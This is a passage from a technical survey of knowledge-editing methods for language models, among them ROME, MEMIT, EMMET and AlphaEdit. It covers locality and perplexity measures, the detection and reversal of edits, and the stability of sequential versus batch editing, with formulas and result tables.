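The model now puts the landmark in Tacoma, but the prompt still counts as a success because "Seattle" is more probable than "Paris". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between the two distributions, where P is the probability before the edit and P* the probability after it:

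KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

The sum covers every token w in the vocabulary and is 0 if the distribution stays the same. In the example, it is about 1.33 if we treat "all others" as a single token.

The published divergence values are around 0.00002, even where ROME lowered the neighbourhood score by 30 points. A sum over the vocabulary could not be that small after such a large change, so the values are probably averages over its roughly 50,000 tokens. They can't be used as thresholds in code that computes the sum, but their ratios can still be compared. In GPT-J, stating the edit before the prompt increased the divergence about fivefold for ROME and by about 60% for capped fine-tuning.

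*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* argues more broadly for comparing the edited model with the original model instead of with an answer key. It gives three reasons. First, the original model may never have known the listed answer, or may word it differently ("MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology"). Second, a fluent name can score well whatever the question was. Third, marking answers right or wrong misses moderate changes. The paper proposes measuring the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at the end of the question. It also proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of the k most probable tokens that stay in the top k after the edit.

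The main experiment used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts at once into Llama 3 8B. MEMIT's λ setting, commonly 15,000, controls how strongly it protects other keys. Weaker protection should cause more side effects.

| λ | CounterFact: true answer beats new one | CounterFact: same top token as before | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: same top token as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
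| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

On zsRE, the usual score rose after editing, even though the model's top token changed on more than half of the questions at the common setting. The usual scores can also fail to show differences between methods. AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on zsRE token accuracy (45.3% against 43.3%) but preserved the top token less often (32.6% against 46.0%).

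Some of this change may not be damage. Writing 2,000 short answers into a chat model may teach it to reply with a bare name where it used to begin a full sentence, which would change the first token and raise the usual score without any loss of knowledge. The new measures are sensitive, but they cover only the first token after the question, so they are best used to choose which answers an editor should read. The experiment did not include ROME, and a single edit should change far less than 2,000 do.

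*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) applies the same principle to the editing itself. This fine-tuning method stops promoting the new answer once its probability reaches a chosen level, 85% in the main experiments. It also penalizes changes to the relative probabilities of all the other tokens at that position, and to the full distribution at each token of the prompt. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, KLOD preserved 44.8% of predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with 1.9% for a similar method without these penalties, but it was less successful on paraphrases (47.4% against 55.8%). KLOD does not make rank-one edits, but its lower stopping point would be easy to try in ROME's search for a value, which normally continues until the new answer's probability is about 95%.

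In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that current tests greatly overestimate the reliability of single edits. They recommend measuring the model's uncertainty as well.

### General ability

Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit is slow. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, propose perplexity as a cheap substitute. For a text of n tokens,

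perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | preceding text))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

One study edited a single CounterFact fact in each fresh copy of GPT-J and measured the copy's perplexity on only 50 sentences. A few of the edited copies had extremely high perplexity. The 30 with the highest did little better than guessing on three benchmarks, and one that was prompted to write text produced nonsense.

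To test whether perplexity tracks ability more generally, researchers created 23 versions each of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, damaged to different degrees. For each model, 20 versions had perplexities between the original value and about 1,000, and three had values of up to about 50,000. The researchers measured perplexity on 1,000 sentences from ME-PPL, a new collection of 10,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages. Higher perplexity went with lower scores on every benchmark, and using fewer sentences made little difference.

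Single ROME edits pushed perplexity above 1,000, the threshold used for collapse, in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2, mostly because of the inconsistent keys in the original code. In the worst case for Llama 2, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, fell from 78.5% to 50.9%.

The usual editing scores can miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edited model passed the locality test and had a normal fluency score of 612, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy was close to chance. Another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, failed the locality test even though the model's perplexity and PIQA accuracy were almost unchanged.

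However, a limit of 1,000 detects only models that are already ruined. Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on three benchmarks after 107 ordinary edits in a row. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending to a passage. In LAMBADA, it predicts a passage's last word, and in Natural Questions, it answers factual questions.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
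|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.3 | 78.5% | 57.1% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| After ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 56.6% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| After MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7% | 47.5% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Guessing | – | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |

After MEMIT, the model could answer almost none of the factual questions, although its perplexity was only a tenth of the limit.

A fixed perplexity limit also doesn't carry over to other texts. GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of 68 on Yang and colleagues' sentences, but *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports 17.8 for it on a set of Wikipedia articles. The relative increase on the same text is a better guide. In that paper's experiments, a single ROME edit raised perplexity by an average of about 1% in Llama 3.2 3B and 9% in Qwen2.5 7B.

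Yang and colleagues also built HardEdit, a set of edits designed to cause collapse. They used GPT-3.5 to generate 1,392 false facts about common one-word subjects that come first in the prompt, then kept the 469 that pushed GPT-2 XL's perplexity above 1,000 when applied with ROME. Because this selection depends on a flaw that consistent keys correct, HardEdit is a good regression test for editing code but is of little use for detecting other kinds of damage.

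A method can also get through HardEdit without collapsing the model because most of its edits fail. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply the whole set to GPT-2 XL in sequence, perplexity never rose above 545, but only about 1.3% of the edits succeeded. Damage results therefore need to be reported with efficacy scores.

### Whether the old fact is still there

Trying to recover the old answer without the original matrix is a more informative test than restoring a saved copy, which is always possible. Holmov and colleagues tried this by multiplying the edited matrix entry by entry with a mask of ones and zeros, so that each zero removed one weight.

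They trained one mask for each combination of model and method. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts. The training favoured masks that made the old answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights and kept the model's output close to the original. They then applied the same mask to edits of facts not used in training.

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old answer likelier again | Same top token as the original model |
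|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The mask cannot contain the old answers to facts absent from its training data, so those answers must come from weights that the edit left intact. The result also supports Holmov and colleagues' claim that different edits depend on a common subset of weights. For ten relations not used in training, the ROME mask reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL but 59% in Llama, so the overlap is less complete in the newer model.

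They also applied the mask before editing, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. Zeroing the 30% of weights that had changed most reversed over 90% of edits in both GPT-2 XL and Llama, so the mask is not the only way to reverse an edit.

Holmov and colleagues believe edits work by "overattention". In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new object's score was about 35 times the normal level, and the contributions of later attention layers then rose sharply. In Llama, the rise was mainly in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these increases and left the later MLPs much as they were before the edit.

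Meng and colleagues' account of recall already predicts that attention carries the new answer. The increase may occur because attention gives the subject more weight, or because it gives the same weight to an unusually large vector, which ROME's search for a value could easily produce. The measurements do not distinguish between these two causes.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related security problem, in which someone downloads a model and suspects that a stranger has edited it, but has neither the original matrix nor a list of suspicious facts.

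Edits were easiest to detect in the older models. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME pushes over 80% of the edited matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes them noticeably more alike. In Llama 3 8B, about half of the rows move each way, and this sign disappears. Another sign relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the largest terms, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each of 100 Wikipedia texts. The average was 2.46 for edited GPT-J and 1.37 for the unedited model. In Llama 3 the gap was smaller, at 1.84 against 1.36. These averages don't measure how often a verdict on one model would be right.

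To identify the new object, Youssef and colleagues retrained other weights in the model to output it from the edited matrix alone. They used a separate classifier to predict which of 30 relations the edit had changed. To reverse an edit, they permanently removed the largest terms of the decomposition. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token matched the original model's.

| Model, after one ROME edit | New object identified | Relation identified (30 choices) | Old output restored | New object still given after reversal |
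|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 57.2% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 26.6% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | – | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Identifying the object required 600 examples of edited matrices from the same model. Anyone able to make them probably has an unedited copy of the model, and subtracting its matrix from the edited one would reveal the edit directly. Reversal is more practical because it needs neither examples nor training.

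Removing the largest term in the edited matrix's singular value decomposition can reverse a ROME edit because the edit is itself a large rank-one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the edit was almost identical to that term (cosine similarity 0.98), and removing it restored 87% of the original outputs. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and removing one term restored 5%. AlphaEdit spreads its changes more widely. Youssef and colleagues could identify the new object it inserted less than 3% of the time, and in Llama 3 they had to remove 2,162 terms from each edited matrix to restore 64% of the outputs.

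Both groups' results indicate that a rank-one edit masks the old fact rather than erasing it. When the edit is no longer in effect, the rest of the model can often restore the old answer. Masking may be enough to correct an outdated fact, but it is not enough to remove private or dangerous information from a model whose weights are public. Even perfect erasure might fail there, since *ThinkEval* (2025) points out that a model can reconstruct an edited fact from connected facts that the edit left unchanged.

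Holmov and colleagues also say masking is why edits fail to carry over to related facts, which is less convincing. Putting a new fact in the prompt leaves the old one fully intact, yet in Cohen and colleagues' tests, facts given in the prompt carried over better than ROME edits did.

### When to undo an edit

The following limits are rules of thumb based on the results above and have not been validated. Anyone editing a model should first make about twenty trial edits to unimportant facts in that model, undoing each one, to see how much the measurements normally vary.

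| Measurement | Amount | Undo the edit if |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on a fixed set of ordinary texts | 50 sentences after every edit, 1,000 before release | it rises by more than 10% |
| Questions about neighbouring subjects | 300 that the unedited model answers correctly | more than 10% of the answers become wrong |
| The same questions after a mention of the edited subject | the same 300, for both models | the edited model gets at least 10 points fewer right than the unedited one |
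| Top token after unrelated prompts | 1,000 prompts | it changes more often than after any trial edit |
| Benchmarks close to the model's intended use | 1,000 questions each | a score falls by more than 3 points |
| Old answer after removing the 15 largest terms of the edited matrix | 20 wordings of the question | it returns even once, if the purpose was to remove information |

The number of prompts depends on how much precision each decision needs. CounterFact supplies only ten neighbourhood prompts per fact, so one changed answer moves the score by 10 points. If 300 questions reveal no new errors, the true rate of new errors is probably below 1%. Using the same questions before and after the edit prevents differences in difficulty from looking like damage.

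The perplexity check should come first because it takes seconds and catches the worst failures. The benchmarks can wait until an edit has passed everything else. Based on the 2023 results, the average ROME edit in GPT-J would fail the check that mentions the subject. Someone editing a model might accept that failure in a program that puts one short question in each prompt, but not in a chat assistant.

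An editor who has no saved copy of the old matrix can undo an edit by subtracting the product of the column and row vectors that the edit added, but rounding can leave small errors in models that store their weights in 16 bits.

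## Making many edits in one model

Batch editing makes many edits in one update, while sequential editing makes them over successive updates. ROME's formula can insert only one new key-value pair at a time, so it can make multiple edits only sequentially. This works for a few facts, but later edits then start to undo earlier ones.

### Why repeating ROME fails

ROME limits each edit's side effects on ordinary text by using C, the covariance of that text's keys. C does not include the keys of earlier edits, so a new edit can disturb those edits.

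The two-dimensional example used to derive the ROME update shows how this happens. The first edit made the matrix return (1, 3) for the subject's key (1, 1). Suppose a second edit should make it return (2, 2.6) for the key (0, 1). The matrix currently returns (0, 2.6) for that key, so the gap is (2, 0). The second edit adds this gap to the output for (0, 1), as intended, but by the formula for side effects it also adds the whole gap to the output for the first subject's key. That output moves from (1, 3) to (3, 3), so the first edit is lost.

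Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, observed this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated within a sample, and wrote each sample into a model one fact at a time. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily, the model forgot a slowly growing number of earlier edits, and its scores on four language tasks slipped. Then a single edit made the model forget almost all the earlier edits and left it unable to do the language tasks, and it became harder and harder to edit. This happened after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample.

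The sudden decline comes from the disabling edits described earlier, which moved the edited layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did. Using consistent keys prevents these edits, but the gradual decline remains because each ordinary edit slightly disturbs the others.

In early comparisons with its successors, ROME's results reflect both the number of edits and its faulty keys. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that repeated ROME edits worked well in GPT-J up to 10 facts and got worse from 32 onwards. After 10,000 edits, the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were all about 50%, the score expected from choosing at random between the old and new answers. The corrected r-ROME kept nearly all of 5,000 sequential edits to the same model, so the faulty keys probably caused much of that loss.

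### MEMIT: many facts in one update

MEMIT, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced in that paper, drops ROME's requirement that the new value be retrieved exactly. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of all the new facts and the columns of V₁ their values. With K₀ for the keys already stored, MEMIT looks for the matrix W' that minimizes

‖W'K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖W'K₀ − WK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, and the second is the disturbance to the old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

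W' = W + R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R holds the difference between the wanted and current output for each fact. C is now an average over sampled keys, and its scale matters, unlike in ROME. The usual λ of 15,000 gives the layer's existing contents the weight of 15,000 typical keys, so 10,000 new facts are no longer a small addition.

For a single fact, this formula gives ROME's update multiplied by s/(s + λ), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. MEMIT therefore makes a smaller version of ROME's change and does not fully reach the target. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared the two on 1,000 single edits, with MEMIT confined to one layer and the corrected code for ROME. Their combined scores were almost identical in GPT-2 XL (89.5 and 89.6) and GPT-J (92.3 for both). In Llama 2 7B, MEMIT did worse on paraphrases (91.7% against 96.7%) and slightly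 better on neighbouring facts (82.8% against 80.8%), as expected from a weaker version of the same edit.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, the range in which causal tracing showed MLPs contributing to recall. For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a residual-stream vector z at the last of these layers, L, that makes the model give the new answer. If h is the present vector there, layer l is asked to supply

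(z − h) / (L − l + 1)

MEMIT therefore updates layer 3 to close one-sixth of the gap. It then runs the model again to measure what remains, and updates layer 4 to close one-fifth of that. This continues up to layer 8, where the update is meant to close all of the remaining gap. MEMIT has to rerun the model after each update because changing layer 3, for example, also changes the keys that reach layer 4.

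Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, with these results.

| Model | Combined | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME repeated | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning with weight decay | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
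| GPT-NeoX, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 |

The GPT-NeoX result is direct evidence that locate-then-edit methods work at 20 billion parameters, whereas the causal traces in that model were only suggestive. GPT-NeoX's scores are a little lower than GPT-J's. MEMIT reduced the neighbourhood score by about 10 points in both models, but fluency fell by 14 in GPT-NeoX and by 2.5 in GPT-J. Because there is only one model of each size, these differences could be due to the choice of settings as easily as to size.

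Real facts gave similar results. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the new answer was the top prediction for 96.7% of edit prompts with MEMIT and 21.0% with repeated ROME. Some kinds of fact were harder to edit than others, and every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. Mixing two kinds of fact in a batch made no difference, since the score was close to the average of the two edited separately. For small numbers of edits, ROME still generalized better to paraphrases than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint.

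### EMMET: many facts with an exact constraint

Gupta and colleagues showed that the exact constraint can also cover a whole batch. Their method, EMMET, minimizes the disturbance to stored keys on condition that every new key retrieves its value exactly. The derivation is the same as ROME's, with one Lagrange multiplier for each fact, and gives

W' = W + R D⁻¹ K₁ᵀ C⁻¹, where D = K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁

D is a square matrix with one row and one column per fact, and its entries measure how much the new keys overlap. With a single fact, D is the denominator in ROME's update.

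The table compares the methods on the same two edits in the two-dimensional example, using the original C and λ = 1 for MEMIT.

| Method | First subject, target (1, 3) | Second subject, target (2, 2.6) | Common key, originally (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one edit after the other | (3, 3) | (2, 2.6) | (1, 0.4) |
| EMMET, both together | (1, 3) | (2, 2.6) | (−1, 0.4) |
| MEMIT, both together | (1.57, 2.31) | (0.71, 2.14) | (0.86, 0.17) |
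| MEMIT, one edit after the other | (2, 2.47) | (1, 2.24) | (1, 0.22) |

EMMET hits both targets but badly disturbs the common key, because two exact constraints leave no freedom in a two-dimensional matrix to protect other keys. MEMIT misses both targets and does the least harm. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, so the conflict between making exact edits and protecting other keys is milder, but it grows with every fact in the batch.

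It is worst when two keys are nearly the same. D then becomes almost impossible to invert accurately, and small rounding errors turn into large weight changes. Gupta and colleagues met this problem in practice and solved it by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of D. This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Replacing D with D + αI in EMMET's formula gives

R (D + αI)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC⁻¹ = R K₁ᵀ (αC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

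The right-hand side is MEMIT's update with α in place of λ. The stabilized EMMET therefore no longer enforces the constraint exactly, and it differs from single-layer MEMIT only in how strongly it protects old keys. This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the two methods perform very similarly for batches of up to 10,000 edits.

Nearly identical keys are common when a batch contains several facts about one subject. For example, the Space Needle's location and its architect share a key but need different values, and no single matrix can return both. A least-squares method would return a compromise between them, which may express neither fact. The random CounterFact samples used in most tests rarely contain such pairs, but a real list of corrections about one company or person would contain many. Checking for nearly identical keys before editing is safer.

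Gupta and colleagues separated MEMIT's formula from its spreading of edits over layers, which also let them measure how many edits one layer can hold. Single-layer MEMIT worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 4,096 in GPT-J and only 256 in Llama 2 7B, the largest of the three models. Beyond those sizes, using several layers helped in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not in Llama 2. They took their settings from earlier work and did not tune them for each batch size, so better settings might raise Llama 2's limit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a bigger model has room for more edits. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that GPT-J, the usual test model, is unusually easy to edit.

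### AlphaEdit: staying out of the way of stored keys

To find the directions that stored keys hardly use, AlphaEdit splits C into its eigenvectors, the directions along which keys vary independently, and keeps only those with eigenvalues close to zero. If the columns of U are these eigenvectors, the projection matrix is

P = UUᵀ

Multiplying a key by P keeps only its component in the unused directions. If the eigenvalues of C in those directions were exactly zero, an update multiplied by P could not change the output for any stored key. In practice, C has no zero eigenvalues once the text sample is large enough, so the protection is only approximate.

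Each update then has the form

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (K_p K_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + μI)⁻¹

K_p contains the keys of all earlier edits, and μ limits the size of the change. AlphaEdit thus differs from MEMIT by adding the projection and taking earlier edits into account. The default μ is 10. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports a similar average for a method that adapts μ to each edit, over 10,000 CounterFact edits to a Llama model.

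*DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared AlphaEdit with older methods by making 3,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The table shows how often the new answer was the model's top prediction, and how often the top prediction on unrelated prompts stayed the same.

| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| MEMIT | 25.7% | 16.9% | 12.7% |
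| AlphaEdit | 85.9% | 46.2% | 53.2% |
| DeltaEdit | 93.8% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

AlphaEdit performs far better than MEMIT, but it still changed the model's answer to nearly half of the unrelated prompts. Llama 3 8B could no longer write a sentence after being edited with MEMIT, while the version edited with AlphaEdit wrote fluently but had learned the wrong facts. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the AlphaEdit version wrote several times that she was born in Moscow.

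### How the damage builds up

Cao and colleagues traced these failures to interference between edits, which they call superimposed noise. Every edit i adds a matrix Δᵢ to the weights. For the key k of a particular edited fact, only that fact's own matrix Δ should change the output. The noise is whatever the other edits add to the squared length of the change:

noise = ‖Σ Δᵢk‖² − ‖Δk‖²

They averaged this over all the edited facts. A second measure is the dot product between one fact's key and another edit's row vector, which determines how strongly that edit responds to the wrong subject. The next table gives both measures for single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, with the noise taken at the last edited layer.

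| Edits made | Noise, MEMIT | Response to wrong subject, MEMIT | Response to wrong subject, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.0215 | 0.0100 |
| 500 | 2,780.7 | 0.0323 | 0.0064 |
| 1,000 | 20,369.8 | 0.2001 | 0.0044 |
| 2,000 | 73,090.2 | 0.3961 | 0.0030 |
| 3,000 | 111,939.2 | 0.4809 | 0.0023 |

The noise is a squared length, so its square root is a fairer measure of the change in the output. The square root rises from about 1.3 at 200 edits to about 335 at 3,000. Between 200 and 500 edits, the noise rises more than 1,500-fold, while the average response to the wrong subject rises by only half. Most of that jump must therefore have another cause, such as much longer column vectors or a few extreme edits that don't show up in the average.

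The noise also depends on whether the column vectors of different edits point in similar directions, since similar vectors add up. When earlier edits disturb a new key unusually strongly, DeltaEdit reduces this overlap by searching for the new value only in directions orthogonal to the earlier columns. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to edits made in batches. It shows that the overlap between two rank-one updates equals the dot product of their columns times the dot product of their rows, so the overlap is zero if either pair is orthogonal. Comparing every pair during the search would take too much memory, so the method instead penalizes the sum of the absolute values in each column, which pushes most entries to zero and makes overlap less likely.

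A simpler sign of trouble is the norm of the edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (2026) reports that collapse coincides with explosive growth in this norm, and proves that common update rules can make it grow exponentially. The proposed remedy, one extra line of code that rescales the weights, postponed collapse by a factor of more than four. The direction of the change also matters. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that the decline in the model's abilities closely tracked damage to the dominant directions of the original matrix, those with the largest singular values. Filtering those directions out of every update preserved more of the model's abilities in sequences of up to 20,000 edits.

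### What keeps a long sequence stable

AlphaEdit combines a projection with a record of earlier edits, K_p, so its success does not show which of the two is responsible. *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the projection without K_p by editing Llama 3 8B in sequence and requiring it to remember only the latest facts. The model stopped writing normally and filled its sentences with brackets and the names of countries, which indicates that the projection alone was not enough to protect it.

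The cause is the approximation in P. AlphaEdit's formula treats each update's small effect on stored keys as zero. Nothing corrects these errors, so they accumulate. Wang and colleagues restored the neglected terms so that each update also repaired the drift left by previous ones, and the model kept its abilities. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.562 before editing, 0.548 after editing with the full formula, and 0.014 after editing without those terms.

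They also proved that the record of earlier edits makes a sequence equivalent to a single batch. The argument is easiest to see in MEMIT's formula. If each update uses

Δ_t = R_t K_tᵀ (λC + Σ K_i K_iᵀ)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all edits up to and including the present one, and R_t measures the gap with the current weights, then the updates add up to exactly the change that one batch would have made. In the two-dimensional example, including the first key in the second update turns the last row of the table into the row above it. No projection is needed.

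Wang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 steps of 100. The methods they tested included PRUNE and RECT, which both compute an ordinary update and then trim it. PRUNE limits the update's largest components, while RECT keeps only the largest relative changes to the weights.

| Method | Earlier edits taken into account | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRUNE | yes | 99.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |
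| PRUNE | no | 56.3 | 53.9 | 48.2 |
| RECT | yes | 99.9 | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| RECT | no | 60.4 | 58.4 | 46.8 |

With the record, both methods did about as well as AlphaEdit and a version of MEMIT that also kept a record. Without it, trimming did not prevent them from failing. Trimming also did some harm, because each trimmed update slightly misses its target. Wang and colleagues' versions correct this error in the next step. Without the correction, RECT's paraphrase score dropped to 83.6. Bosch's slides for *The Labyrinth and the Thread* (2026) extend the check to 10,000 edits and report that perplexity exceeded 300,000 when the sequence of edits did not match a batch.

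Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, agree that sequential edits should match a single batch of edits, but argue that AlphaEdit does not achieve this. They made 10,000 edits one at a time, a much harder test than 20 steps of 100 edits. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, ordinary sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed after 2,000 edits, whereas editing 10,000 facts in one batch still worked.

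The two papers can be reconciled because they treat the new values differently. The proof of equivalence assumes that every fact has a fixed value vector. Ordinary sequential editing searches for each value in the already edited model, so the value depends on the damage from all earlier edits. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that this causes slight differences. The differences are slight over 20 steps, but not over thousands. Liu and colleagues keep a copy of the original weights and compute every key and value from it, so the proof applies.

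They also derived upper bounds on how much the matrix's norm can grow after t edits, assuming that keys and gaps stay below a fixed length.

| What each update protects | Growth of the limit |
|---|---|
| Original keys only (repeated MEMIT or ROME) | proportional to t |
| Original keys and earlier edits, gaps measured on the edited model | proportional to 1 + log t |
| The same, with keys and gaps taken from the original model | constant |

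In the first case, each update can be as large as the one before, so the limit on the total change grows linearly with the number of edits. In the second, the growing record makes the t-th update at most about 1/t of that size, so the limit grows only logarithmically. After 10,000 edits, 1 + log t is about 10. Liu and colleagues point out that near collapse the gaps grow along with the weights. Their assumption then fails, so the linear limit no longer applies and each update can make the next one larger. This is consistent with the exponential growth proved in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing*.

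MEMIT with their correction declined only modestly in Qwen3-8B. Between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits, the share of edit prompts for which the model ranked the new answer first fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, and the share of paraphrases fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The norms of the five edited layers grew by 4% to 25%. Preservation of unrelated facts was low, at 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The benchmark may account for some of this, since an unedited model often does not rank CounterFact's listed answer first, but it is unclear how much harm the first 1,000 edits did.

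Explanations of long-run stability differ. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies methods that compute updates from gradients, and tests them on up to 20,000 edits in steps of 100. It attributes their stability to a running normalization of the gradients, combined with regression that penalizes large weight changes. These methods work differently from those that descend from ROME, so the explanations conflict less than they seem to. For ROME's descendants, the evidence favours using the key covariance to protect the original memories and a record of the keys already edited to protect earlier edits. Trimming each update afterwards gained only a few hundred edits in Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.

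### One batch or many updates

All the results below come from CounterFact. Rows marked "beats old" use its usual test, which checks whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. A ruined model scores about 50% on this test.

| Model and method | Updates | Scoring | Edit prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 of 10,000 facts | beats old | 98.9% | 88.6% |
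| GPT-NeoX, MEMIT | 1 of 10,000 facts | beats old | 97.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 3,000 of 1 fact | beats old | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 3,000 of 1 fact | beats old | 98.4% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 3,000 of 1 fact | beats old | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MEMIT matched to a batch | 10,000 of 1 fact | top answer | 91.3% | 49.0% |

The number of updates matters at least as much as the number of facts. Differences between the models make some of these rows hard to compare, but the same MEMIT formula that wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one update destroyed Llama 3 8B when applied 3,000 times. Liu and colleagues' comparison within one model leads to the same conclusion. A claim that a method "supports 10,000 edits" therefore means little without the batch size.

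An editor who still has the original weights can avoid most of the problem by returning to them whenever new corrections arrive and writing the old and new facts together as one batch. The editor can store the keys and values of the old facts, so only the new ones need a search. To withdraw an edit, the editor just leaves it out of the next batch.

If a fact changes twice, the second value has to replace the first in the record. Otherwise the update protects both values and produces a result between them, as it does with two facts about one subject. Meng and colleagues excluded such conflicts from their tests, while Wang and colleagues give a version of the update that removes the old pair.

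Starting again is not always possible, for example when the model must stay in service between corrections. The editor then needs to store a copy of the original weights for computing keys and values, along with the sum of key products from all earlier edits, which takes the same space as C regardless of the number of edits. When several layers are edited, sequential edits no longer exactly match a batch edit, because each layer's update changes the next layer's keys. Liu and colleagues found that their method still performed well with several edited layers, but their proof does not cover that case.

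## Moving the method to larger models and other architectures

Someone moving from GPT-2 XL to a larger model can usually still edit at the subject's last token, which has worked well in nearly every model researchers have tried. The best layer varies widely between models, and model size does little to predict it.

### Traces in smaller and larger models

Meng and colleagues ran causal traces on five models, from GPT-2 Medium with 334 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the prompts from GPT-2 XL, dropped those the larger model would complete differently, and adjusted the noise to the size of its embeddings. All five models showed the pattern seen in GPT-2 XL, with a strong MLP effect at the subject's last token and a dominant attention effect at the prompt's last token. The layer where the MLP effect peaked varied by model.

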